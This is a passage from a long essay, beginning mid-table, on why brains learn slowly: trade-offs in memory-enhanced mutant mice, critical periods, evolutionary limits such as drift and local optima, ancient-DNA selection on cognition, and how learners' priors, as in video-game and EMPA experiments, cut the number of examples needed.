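| No GCN2 | Finding a platform after weak training | Remembering where a shock happened |
| No Cdk5 in the adult forebrain | Remembering fear, unlearning fear, learning a platform's new position | Nothing that Lee reports |
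| No PKR | Finding places, remembering fear, unlearning fear | Nothing that Lee reports, but the hippocampus was more excitable |

In the second and third rows, stronger memories seem to make an animal less flexible, as one might expect from the theory of interference. But the mice without Cdk5 became better at both forming and revising memories. Faster learning evidently doesn't have to make an animal less flexible, at least in tests like these.

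Pain is not a consistent side effect either. One of Lee's other strains has a more active form of CREB, a protein that switches on genes involved in long-term memory. A study of these mice is titled *Genetic enhancement of neuropathic and inflammatory pain by forebrain upregulation*, but in its formalin test they licked the injected paw less than normal mice did.

Making connections between neurons easier to strengthen does not reliably improve learning. Lee also lists 13 kinds of mice with increased long-term potentiation but no improvement in memory, and 12 of them did worse than normal mice on at least one test. The results fit the idea that there is a best level of plasticity, although many of these mutations also disrupted other things.

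Hills and Hertwig's inference is stronger for the changes in which researchers deleted a gene, which make up just over half of the 47. Natural mutations can easily have the same effect as a deletion, because many different mutations can disable the same gene. If one copy in a million acquires such a mutation each generation, a population of a million mice, with two copies each, will produce about two new broken copies of every gene per generation. Natural selection has therefore had many opportunities to favor the loss of most of these genes, which makes it more plausible that losing them has a hidden disadvantage.

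Two things weaken this argument. First, some of the deletions affected only part of the brain or only adults, unlike most natural mutations that break a gene. Second, many of the other deletions may improve memory only in animals that have no working copy of the gene. When a mutation is rare, hardly any animal inherits two broken copies, so selection has little chance to favour it.

### Mice with a human gene

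Evolution may have sped up some human learning through changes to FOXP2, a gene involved in speech. In *Humanized Foxp2 accelerates learning by enhancing transitions from declarative to procedural performance* (2014), Schreiweis, Bornschein and colleagues gave mice the two human-specific changes in the FOXP2 protein, and the mice learned some mazes faster. Discover magazine reports that they took seven days instead of 11, while another news report, *Human language gene makes mice smarter*, gives eight days instead of 12.

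According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Neuroscientists identify key role language gene*, mice with the human version of the FoxP2 gene learned faster than normal mice when they could begin by paying attention to places and then turn the correct response into a habit. They did no better when a task required only one type of memory. Brembs (2014), in *Humanized FoxP2 and the timing of habits*, explains that learning about the outside world usually dominates at first and probably holds back the formation of habits, which gives an animal time to practise. The human version of the gene seems to make the shift to habit happen earlier.

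Forming habits sooner is useful if food stays in one place, but could be a handicap if it moves. The review *FOXP2* reports that mice with the human version of the gene explored less and had lower dopamine levels. It mentions no other significant difference in almost 300 measurements. About 15 of 300 measurements should differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers probably used a stricter one, which would make small drawbacks easy to miss.

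Even if the change has no drawbacks, its absence in wild mice may not be a failure of evolution. Brembs speculates that the change helped human infants master the movements of speech earlier. Mice don't speak, so it might do little for them.

### Why does childhood plasticity end?

A critical period is a time, usually early in life, when experience has lasting effects on how the brain develops. *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013) describes molecular "brakes" that help to end it. One is histone deacetylase, an enzyme that affects how tightly cells pack their DNA and therefore which genes they use. Another involves signals linked to myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres.

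Removing a limit on learning can restore abilities that seemed lost. When researchers block histone deacetylase in adult mice, the animals can recover from amblyopia, which is poor vision that develops when the brain doesn't receive normal input from an eye early in life. They can also acquire preferences for sounds that mice normally acquire only when young. So adults lose this plasticity at least partly because their cells produce molecules that suppress it, not simply because their brains wear out.

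Limits on learning may protect what an animal has already learned. Some of the best evidence concerns perineuronal nets, mesh-like structures that form around certain neurons as an animal matures. Training can erase a learned fear in very young animals, but in adults it only suppresses the fear, which may return. In 2009, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues treated adult animals to dissolve the nets in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Training could then erase fears that the animals learned after the treatment.

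Daniela Carulli and colleagues found an even clearer trade-off in 2020. They dissolved the nets in part of the cerebellum of mice, then taught the mice to blink at a signal. The mice learned better than normal but did not retain the response as well.

Their experiment also suggests a way around the trade-off. In untreated mice, the nets weakened during learning and recovered once the animals had mastered the task. The adult brain can evidently weaken the nets when it needs to, and a treatment that did the same for a few weeks might give a patient most of the benefit with less risk. Some limits on learning also protect connections that are not worth keeping, such as those that cause amblyopia in an adult.

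### Reopening a critical period in people

Gervain and colleagues tried to reopen a critical period in humans with valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that blocks histone deacetylase. They chose absolute pitch, the ability to identify a musical note without hearing another for comparison. People who have it usually began musical training before age six.

In the experiment, 24 healthy young men with little or no musical training took valproate or a placebo for two weeks. In the second week, they watched a ten-minute video each day that paired six notes with names such as Sarah and David. They then heard 18 piano tones and had to name each one. Guessing would give three correct answers on average. The 11 men on valproate averaged 5.09, and the 12 on the placebo averaged 3.50. A computer fault destroyed the remaining man's data.

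After a break, 18 of the men switched treatments and trained on the names of six new notes. This time both groups scored near chance, 2.75 on valproate and 3.33 on the placebo. Gervain and colleagues suggest that the first set of names interfered with the second. That is plausible, but the evidence for the drug still comes from a single comparison of 23 people.

At the end, 17 of the 18 men also correctly guessed when they had taken valproate, mostly because of side effects such as drowsiness and nausea. The valproate group named only 28% of the tones correctly, compared with 70% to 99% for people with absolute pitch. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* likewise notes that the improvement fell well short of the usual standard.

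The study also couldn't rule out that the drug did harm. In the first round, the placebo group's average score on a word-learning test rose by 12 points after treatment, while the valproate group's fell by nearly two. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people, only a large difference would have been. The researchers also didn't test whether the drug weakened older memories, which is the harm one would expect if the limits on learning protect them.

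More recent evidence suggests that the window never closes completely. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, trained adult musicians online without any drug. Of the 48 who started, 12 completed enough training to be included in the analysis, averaging 21 hours each. Two learned to name all 12 notes. In the final test they were right 89% and 78% of the time, up from 36% each. One of them had not begun musical training until 24. But average accuracy for all 12 musicians rose only from 14% to 32%, so most remained far from absolute pitch.

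It isn't obvious that children learn this faster. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which children took between one and a half and three years to learn all the notes, whereas their two best adults needed 18 and 21 hours of training. Nobody has compared children and adults using the same lessons and tests, so the difference between them may be smaller than the idea of a critical period suggests.

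### What do people with exceptional memory lack?

Hills and Hertwig also used people with remarkable memories as evidence of a trade-off. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because each change of expression made a face look different to him. Hills and Hertwig suggest that he couldn't separate what mattered from what didn't. But this is only one case, and his trouble with faces may have had another cause.

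People with highly superior autobiographical memory provide a better test because researchers have studied dozens of them. Many can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Aurora LePort and colleagues reported in 2012 that they did no better than others on most standard laboratory memory tests. In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that they were just as likely as others to form false memories. In a typical false-memory test, someone studies words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later wrongly remembers seeing "sleep".

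In a 2016 experiment, LePort and colleagues asked people with exceptional memory and people with ordinary memory about events from different times in the past. Both groups recalled about the same number of events from a week earlier, but those with exceptional memory recalled more from a month, a year or ten years earlier. So they apparently learn about their own lives no faster than other people, but forget more slowly.

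Hills and Hertwig cite evidence that fast learning conflicts with lasting memory. Conditions that make practice harder at first often lead to better retention. But that research varies how people are taught rather than the brain itself. People with exceptional memory show that a brain can retain more without taking in less.

They also tend to have more obsessive habits than other people, and those with stronger obsessive tendencies gave more consistent accounts when LePort and colleagues questioned them again. The habits could be another disadvantage of having such a memory. They could also be its cause, since people who keep going over their past may remember it better. These people are not known to reason or generalise worse than others, although one might expect them to if too much memory obscured general patterns.

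### Would researchers notice the costs?

Anyone who tests for enough side effects will eventually find one by chance. The pain in the NR2B mice is unlikely to be due to chance, since Zhuo reports that it also appeared in a second line of the mice and there is a plausible mechanism. The evidence is weaker for a side effect seen in only one strain and one experiment.

Researchers may also miss adverse effects because they don't test for them. Lee reports such effects for only a handful of the 47 changes, but the others may have them too. Lee recommends a standard set of tests for movement, pain, anxiety, social behaviour and flexibility, which researchers had not applied consistently.

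Mice without a gene called RGS14 learn better, and Jabr reports in *Handicapped by Our Genes?* that two neuroscientists suspected harmful effects would eventually appear. They may have been right. But if people assume that every strain without a known drawback has a hidden one, no experiment can count against the idea that better learning comes with a trade-off.

A better approach is to predict where the altered mice should do worse, and noisy conditions are a good candidate. In most of these tests, the hidden platform stays put for days, and one shock is enough to show that a place is dangerous. When observations contain no randomness, the best learning rate is close to 1, so a mouse that learns too much from each event will look smarter than its littermates. Extra NR2B made mice quicker both to learn a fear and to lose it, as a higher learning rate would. If that is the explanation, they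 should do worse than normal mice when the platform's position varies randomly around an average, or when food follows a signal only some of the time.

Other drawbacks also go unnoticed in the laboratory. In flies bred for learning, the most serious one appeared when larvae had too little food, a problem caged mice never face. In a 2009 feature for *Nature*, the journalist Jonah Lehrer described a strain of mice from Alcino Silva's laboratory that learned well but reacted fearfully to a fairly harmless stimulus. A wild mouse that hid from harmless things would lose feeding time. The most direct test would be to release improved and normal mice into a large enclosure with limited food and count the offspring of each.

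Even if all 47 changes turned out to have harmful side effects, that would not show that faster learning always does. The known side effects have little in common. One strain feels more pain, another is slow to unlearn fear, and a third behaves repetitively. If faster learning itself caused these problems, we would expect the same one to keep turning up. The variety suggests that many of them come from changing a molecule with several functions, in more of the brain than necessary. Further mutations could in principle remove such side effects one by one, for example by confining extra NR2B to the hippocampus.

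## What could natural selection not reach, or not finish?

A mouse with extra NR2B only in its hippocampus might learn faster without feeling more pain. If that mouse would also leave more offspring, wild mice lack the improvement only because evolution has not produced it. Bostrom and colleagues divide such failures into three kinds. Living things may be fundamentally unable to make the improvement, a population may be stuck at a local optimum, or the improvement may need more generations than there have been, which they call a lag.

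### Nerves and wires

A nerve fibre passes a signal along by letting charged atoms through its membrane at one point after another. The fastest human fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while an electrical signal in a copper cable travels at roughly 200 million metres per second. Metal nerves would be useful to any animal fleeing a predator. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that although bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, organisms have no way to join them into continuous metal.

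Evolution did speed up signals in other ways. One was to make the nerve fibre thicker. Squid have a fibre about half a millimetre wide that carries signals at around 25 metres per second. Another was to wrap the fibre in myelin, which lets a frog's fibre reach the same speed with a cross-section about 1,700 times smaller.

Slow signals limit how much a brain can do in a second, but they probably don't explain why it needs so many examples. Burke and colleagues' mice needed far fewer trials when the trials were minutes further apart, and minutes are far longer than the small fraction of a second a signal takes to cross a mouse's brain. Faster signals might still help indirectly, by letting a brain replay each experience more often before the next one.

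### Stuck on a lower peak

The vertebrate eye is a standard example of a local optimum in the nervous system. The nerve fibres in our retinas run in front of the cells that detect light, and leave through a hole that creates a blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. Natural selection could not easily reverse the vertebrate retina in small steps, because a half-reversed retina would probably be worse than either design. The example is open to dispute, since the vertebrate arrangement has the advantage of putting the light-detecting cells next to a rich blood supply.

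Some local optima would take billions of generations to escape. Suppose two mutations in the same gene would together give an advantage of 5%, but either one alone is a 1% disadvantage, and each arises in one gene copy in 100 million per generation. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of the gene, and selection removes the single mutations so quickly that, on average, only 0.04 copies carry one at any time. The other mutation would have to arise in one of those copies, and even then the pair would have only about a one in ten chance of spreading. On average, this would take around 25 billion generations.

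Evolution can still get past some obstacles of this kind, because many pairs of mutations are possible and a harmless first mutation can spread by luck.

A population can also get stuck when a gene has both helpful and harmful effects. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of APOE ε4, a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. Other genes usually evolve to counteract the harm, but this can take a long time. Some mutations that improve memory in mice may be in the same position.

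Nobody knows whether the brain's way of learning is only a local optimum, better than similar designs but worse than some very different one. If there is a better way to store memories than by changing connections that many memories share, a brain would presumably need many new parts at once to use it.

### How long does an improvement take to spread?

Suppose each copy of a new gene variant gives its carrier an advantage *s*, and let *p* be the variant's share of all copies of the gene. Each generation, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by a factor of 1 + *s*, so their natural logarithm rises by about *s*.

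A variant with an advantage of 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to rise from a frequency of 0.01% to 50%. At 25 years per generation, that is about 230,000 years. Over that rise, the log odds of the variant go from −9.21 to zero, and selection increases them by about 0.001 per generation, so the number of generations is 9.21/0.001.

Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure but call the mutation recessive, meaning it has an effect only in people with two copies. A recessive mutation would take far longer to spread. When the variant's frequency is 0.01%, only one person in 100 million has two copies, so selection barely affects its frequency. Spreading then takes roughly 1/(*s* × starting frequency), or ten million generations.

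| Advantage | Generations from 0.01% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per copy | about 930 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% per copy | about 9,200 | 230,000 |
| 0.01% per copy | about 92,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.1%, only with two copies | about 10 million | 250 million |

These figures leave out the time it takes for the mutation to appear. At the mutation rate in the earlier example, a population of 10,000 would produce a particular mutation once every 5,000 generations. Most beneficial mutations then disappear by chance while they are still rare. One with an advantage of 0.1% has about a 0.2% chance of spreading, so a successful one would take 2.5 million generations to arise on average. That is over 60 million years, longer than apes have existed.

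The strongest case that evolution failed to make humans learn faster is that faster learning depended on one particular mutation with a small advantage, which human ancestors could easily have gone without. But most of the inherited differences between people in complex traits come from thousands of variants that already exist. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, the geneticist David Reich argues that selection can shift such traits within hundreds or thousands of years, without waiting for new mutations.

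Selection has an enormous amount of genetic variation to act on. Suppose 1,000 variants affect a trait equally and each has a frequency of 50%. Someone with only the favourable versions would be √2,000, or about 45, standard deviations above average. Nobody expects the effects to keep adding up that far, but a shortage of mutations is still unlikely to have prevented slightly faster learning. Such a shortage better explains why brains lack some entirely new mechanism.

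### Flaws too small for selection to remove

Chance affects how long people live and how many children they have, so a slightly better gene variant can become rarer and a slightly worse one more common. Biologists call these random changes in frequency genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, and it outweighs selection when a variant's effect on fitness is smaller than about one divided by the population size.

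The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed that selection improves a trait only until each remaining improvement is too small to outweigh genetic drift, a limit he called the "drift barrier". He applied the idea to the accuracy with which cells copy DNA, which tends to be lower in species with small populations.

Drift can also spread mutations that do slight harm. Let *x* = 4*Ns*, where *N* is the population size and *s* is now the disadvantage of each copy. Compared with a harmless mutation, a harmful one's chance of taking over the population is:

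*x* / (e^*x* − 1)

For much of prehistory, the ancestors of people today experienced about as much random genetic drift as an idealized population of 10,000. At that size, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.001% per copy is 81% as likely to spread to everyone as a harmless one. A mutation that lowers it by 0.01% is 7% as likely, and one that lowers it by 0.1% has practically no chance. Selection could therefore do little about mutations with the smallest of these effects. If 10,000 of them had spread to everyone, each person would have two copies of each, and together they would lower fitness by about 18%.

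So human brains may well contain many small flaws that bring no benefit. But drift cannot be the general reason animals learn slowly. In a population of a million flies, selection would reliably prevent even the 0.001% mutation from taking over, yet Mery and Kawecki's flies learned slowly until selective breeding made them learn faster.

### What damaged genes do to human cognition

Selection cannot keep a population free of seriously harmful mutations either, because new ones keep arising. If one in a million copies of a gene breaks each generation, and each broken copy reduces its carrier's offspring by 1%, the share of broken copies settles at one in a million divided by 1%, or one in 10,000. People have about 20,000 genes, so most will carry a few broken copies.

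*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of rare, damaging mutations in protein-coding genes, using UK Biobank genetic data from 454,787 people. It identified eight genes in which rare mutations that cut a protein short were associated with less schooling, slower reactions or lower scores on a reasoning test. People with such a mutation in one of these genes, KDM5B, had on average 1.51 fewer years of schooling and scored about 0.55 standard deviations lower in reasoning. By comparison, each copy of a typical common variant linked to schooling changes it by only 1.4 weeks.

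Damaging mutations explain little of the variation between people because each is rare. In the analysis of schooling, a score based on common variants accounted for 1.3% of the variation, while rare damaging mutations in the genes least tolerant of damage accounted for about 0.2%. The size of these effects suggests that removing all those mutations would raise average schooling by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

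*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) also found that, among 76,783 UK Biobank participants without schizophrenia, those with damage to such genes had lower cognitive ability. Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* describes a study of 6,495 British children in which rare damaging variants had about as strong a link with IQ as premature birth did. The link was strongest at age four and weaker by 16, so children seem to outgrow some of the effect.

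Chen and colleagues tested nearly 16,000 genes and found none in which a broken copy was associated with significantly more schooling. In mice, by contrast, just over half of the 47 genetic changes that improved memory were deletions. The human study would have missed small improvements, and few of its participants can have had two broken copies of the same gene. But if 200 participants had a broken copy of a particular gene, the study would probably have detected an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. Therefore, as Yudkowsky's law would predict, breaking a single copy of a gene does not seem to be an easy way to improve human cognition.

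### Was selection still raising cognitive ability?

If humans learned slowly because natural selection had too little time, we might expect cognitive ability to have kept rising until recently. Researchers can look for this in ancient DNA by calculating a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, together with 6,438 modern ones. Migration had changed the frequency of most variants, so they looked for variants that rose or fell consistently in different places and periods, after allowing for how closely the people were related. They identified 479 regions of the genome where they were at least 99% confident of selection. Outside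 a group of immune genes, the median advantage was 0.86% per generation, enough to take a variant from a frequency of 0.01% to 50% in about 27,000 years.

The polygenic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Nearly all of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection.

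A rise of 0.74 in the score predicts a smaller rise in intelligence. If the score accounts for 10% of the variation in test results today, the expected rise in results is 0.74 × √0.1 = 0.23 standard deviations, or about 3.5 IQ points. The full genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many variants.

The selection was also weak. Over 400 generations, the score rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation, so people one standard deviation above average left about 0.2% more offspring. Under the assumptions used earlier for field studies, detecting such an advantage in a living population would require a sample of more than half a million people.

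### What do the scores measure?

Geneticists have misread polygenic scores before. Groups with different ancestry often live in different conditions, so a variant that is more common in one group can seem to affect a trait even when it doesn't. According to The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, researchers learned in 2019 that this problem explained all or nearly all of the apparent evidence for selection on height in Europe.

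Akbari and colleagues checked for the same error. Their own evidence of selection on height disappeared once they corrected for ancestry, but their evidence of selection on schooling remained. It also remained when they weighted the variants by their effects in East Asians, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to those of ancient Europe. It was weaker but still present when they used effects measured by comparing members of the same family.

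So selection probably acted on these variants, but not necessarily because it favoured intelligence. Coop and Przeworski (2022), in *A reply to Harden*, object to the assumption that every variant linked to schooling works through the student's own brain. Many of the variants that raise the scores for schooling and test performance also lower the scores for body fat and diabetes risk, so selection might have acted on metabolism. Reich suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that selection might instead have favoured a tendency to plan ahead, or to have fewer children and invest more in each.

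A variant's effect can also depend on the society. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide or even reverse a genetic effect. A variant that helps someone sit through school today might have done something quite different for a Bronze Age herder. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, writes that neighbouring variants occur together in different patterns in different populations, so a score based on living people may work poorly for ancient ones. The method also assumes that selection on each variant stayed constant, so it can miss variants where selection changed.

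If the scores do reflect something about learning, their history suggests that the peak moved when people's way of life changed. A population that only needed more time would have kept improving, but the rise almost stopped 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland the score for schooling even fell during the past century. The scores also changed too much for a population at a fixed peak.

Hawks thinks that population growth also sped up evolution, since a hundred times as many people produce a hundred times as many useful mutations. But Akbari and colleagues found that at most a third of the variants they detected look like new mutations that selection had favoured ever since they arose. Most of the rest were much older, which again suggests that changing conditions mattered more than a shortage of mutations.

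### Three million years of brain growth

Three million years ago, human ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The average today is about 1,350. This growth was extremely slow per generation, though people often describe it as explosive.

If the standard deviation of brain size was always 8% of the average, a threefold increase amounts to about 14 standard deviations, or roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per generation over 120,000 generations. With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of 0.0004, the same figure Bostrom and colleagues cite for human brain weight during the last ice ages and the warmer periods between them.

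Selection can work much faster than this. In the earlier example where fast learners left 5% more offspring, the population changed over 100 times as quickly, and guppy breeders needed only two generations to produce a clear difference in brain size. If human ancestors had been far below the best brain size for their circumstances, and had the genetic variation to increase it, their brains should have grown much faster. It seems more likely that they stayed close to the best size, which rose slowly as diet, tools and social life changed. But an average over three million years could also hide short bursts of growth between long periods when the population was stuck.

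Brains may since have become smaller. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly 1,000 skulls and concluded that brains began shrinking about 3,000 years ago. They suggested this happened because people in complex societies could rely more on what others knew. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed the finding in 2022, pointing out that more than half of the skulls came from the past century and few came from around the time of the proposed decrease. When they reanalysed the data, they found no decrease. DeSilva and colleagues still maintain that brains have shrunk. Even if they have, smaller bodies might be part of the reason.

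### Are humans barely clever enough for civilisation?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The reasoning is that if intelligence rises gradually, the first species able to start a civilisation will do so before it has had time to become much cleverer.

This follows only if civilisation begins soon after a species becomes clever enough, but human history suggests a long delay. Reich told the Dwarkesh Podcast that almost everyone alive today descends largely from a population that lived about 70,000 years ago. Its descendants later invented farming independently on several continents, so their common ancestors presumably already had the necessary abilities. Yet nobody farmed until about 12,000 years ago, when the climate became unusually stable. The ability to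 farm may even be 300,000 years old. Poor conditions, rather than limited intelligence, seem to have delayed farming for much of that time.

But 300,000 years is only 12,000 generations. If intelligence rose as slowly as brain size did, it would have increased by about 1.4 standard deviations in that time. Humans could therefore be fairly close to the minimum, as Bostrom suggested, despite the delay.

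The best brain for a hunter-gatherer could be one that is only just good enough to build a steam engine, so evolution need not have failed if humans are close to the minimum intelligence for civilisation, as Bostrom suggests. But his suggestion undermines the idea that humans are near the upper limit of what any brain could do, because natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for reaching that limit.

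### Is every limit an adaptation?

In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that every trait exists because selection favoured it. They used the example of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Putting a dome on rounded arches always leaves curved triangular spaces between the arches, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces for them.

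Slow learning could be a by-product in the same way. For example, the proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks, so some memories might fade simply because cells replace the parts that store them. (The evidence that brains actively promote forgetting suggests that this is not the whole explanation.)

Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists tend to replace a failed adaptive explanation with another, and that they treat trade-offs as the only thing that prevents perfection. The same criticism applies to anyone who blames slow learning first on energy, then on pain, and then on some undiscovered harm.

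Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in a 1990 review. Such a model assumes what options an animal has, what it gains from each, and what limits the animal, then predicts what it will do. A wrong prediction shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, so the model tests the assumptions and not whether evolution is perfect.

Parker studied how long male dung flies mate. The longer a male mates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer. A male spends about two and a half hours finding and guarding a female. The formula that Hills and Hertwig later used for attention predicts that he should mate for 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36.

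Some research on learning has made predictions that could have failed. Behrens and colleagues, for example, used a model of an ideal learner to predict how much people's learning rates should rise when conditions became less stable. But nobody has made a comparable prediction of how many examples a human should need to learn a word or a skill. That would require knowing which faster-learning brains human ancestors could have evolved, and how each would have affected the number of children they raised.

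## How much of a person's learning speed was inherited?

The number of examples a person needs also depends on what they already assume. People might learn quickly because the brain has a good learning method, or because evolution and childhood have supplied the right assumptions. In the first case, engineers have to find that method, or one as good, before a machine can learn as fast. In the second, a machine with an ordinary method could learn just as fast once it had the same assumptions.

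These starting assumptions, called a learner's prior, can make a big difference to how fast someone learns. Suppose a child gets stung every time they brush against a plant, and is working out whether it always stings or stings only half the time. Each sting is twice as likely if the plant always stings, so it doubles the odds of "always". A child who expects plants to be consistent, and starts with odds of 16 to 1 in favour, needs three stings to be 99% sure. A child with no opinion needs seven, and a child who starts with odds of 16 to 1 against needs eleven. All three update their odds in the same way, so only their priors explain the difference.

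### Playing a game without the usual clues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on such assumptions. In the game, the player climbs ladders to fetch a key and takes it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers made different versions by hiding or changing clues while keeping the layout and goal the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

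| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as spikes like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
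| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing | about 20 | about 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, so the average for everyone who tried could have been even longer.

Even these players could still use some priors, because things fell and the left arrow key moved the character left. They also knew that games have goals, and presumably expected objects not to vanish for no reason. Dubey and his co-workers then built a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard to finish themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

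Dubey and colleagues checked whether hiding the clues had simply made the screen harder to make sense of, whatever the player already knew. They tested a program that learns by trial and error on a smaller game. It did no worse without most of the clues, but took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The program was designed on the assumption that a visual pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so it also had a prior.

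On the ordinary version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. Disguising the objects and surfaces raised the number for people to 6,500 but made little difference to the program. People's lead therefore fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The rest of their lead may come from priors they could still use, but it may also come from a better way of learning.

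Some of the priors in the experiment cannot be innate. Nobody inherits the knowledge that keys open doors, and hiding what the objects were more than doubled the playing time. Hiding where the objects were slowed players even more. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies have a simple version of the idea that the world contains separate objects by two months, but cannot recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. The clues that mattered most were roughly those that babies grasp first. This is what we would expect if evolution had supplied the most useful assumptions, although babies could also have learned something in two months.

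Priors can also make people do worse. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### A program with human-like assumptions

Another way to test the importance of priors is to give them to a machine. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called EMPA that starts with some of the ideas people bring to a video game. Its starting assumptions are that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that objects affect each other only when they touch. Two more are that some objects chase or avoid others, and that a player wins or loses when no objects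 of a particular kind are left.

EMPA works out which rules best explain what it has seen, then simulates possible moves and picks promising ones. It also explores by trying to bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured block. They scored efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA scored higher than people on about two-thirds of the games and was within a factor of ten of them on 79. A well-known program that started without assumptions like EMPA's was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

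A rough calculation shows how assumptions can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. With ten kinds of objects, EMPA's assumptions allow about 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. A learner that could rule out half of the remaining games with each observation would need only about 125 observations to find the right one. People usually finished these games within 1,000 steps. Tsividis and colleagues gave every allowed game the same initial probability, so all of EMPA's prior knowledge was in the assumptions that excluded other games.

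Fast learning in these games required good exploration and planning as well as good assumptions. When the researchers replaced EMPA's curiosity-driven exploration with random exploration, it failed at many of the games. It also failed more often when they removed parts of its planning.

EMPA's assumptions also matched its world unusually well. It received a list of objects and positions, so it never had to work out from raw pixels what the objects were. The researchers expressed its possible rules in the same language they used to write the games, and it could never have learned a rule outside that language, such as magnets pulling on things from a distance. The experiment therefore shows that the right priors can bring a machine close to human speed, but not how a machine could get priors that work in the real world. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people get their priors.

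### What fits in a genome?

If people get many of their priors from evolution, the genome has to hold them. It has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. Each position holds two bits because there are four possible letters, so the total is about six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes because it counts a whole byte for each letter.) The largest AI models take up terabytes. Much of the genome's capacity must also go to functions unrelated to learning, such as running a cell.

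The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome of the roundworm from the first section, by contrast, has more than enough room to list every connection between the worm's 302 neurons.

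So evolution cannot have stored every connection of a trained human brain in the genome. But it could have stored important assumptions, because even a very short one can save a learner a great many examples. The assumption that similar-looking things behave alike fits in a sentence. EMPA considered only 14 types of interaction between objects, which take almost no space to list.

Counting the letters in the genome is also a crude way to measure what a newborn is born with. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* points out that "encoding" is a metaphor, since genes have their normal effects only in a suitable environment. A developing brain can depend on regular features of the womb without the genome having to specify them.

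### Rules instead of connections

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that the genome contains rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size.

Such rules can produce elaborate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind their biological parents did. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from such innate wiring rather than from clever learning. Innate wiring can also prepare an animal to learn. Young rats inherit the ability to make mental maps and begin to form one the first time they explore outside the nest, but they have to learn what goes on it.

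Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules could produce a capable network. They trained a small network, representing the genome, to generate the connections of a network about 300 times larger. The larger network recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own. Guessing would give 10%, and full training gives about 98%.

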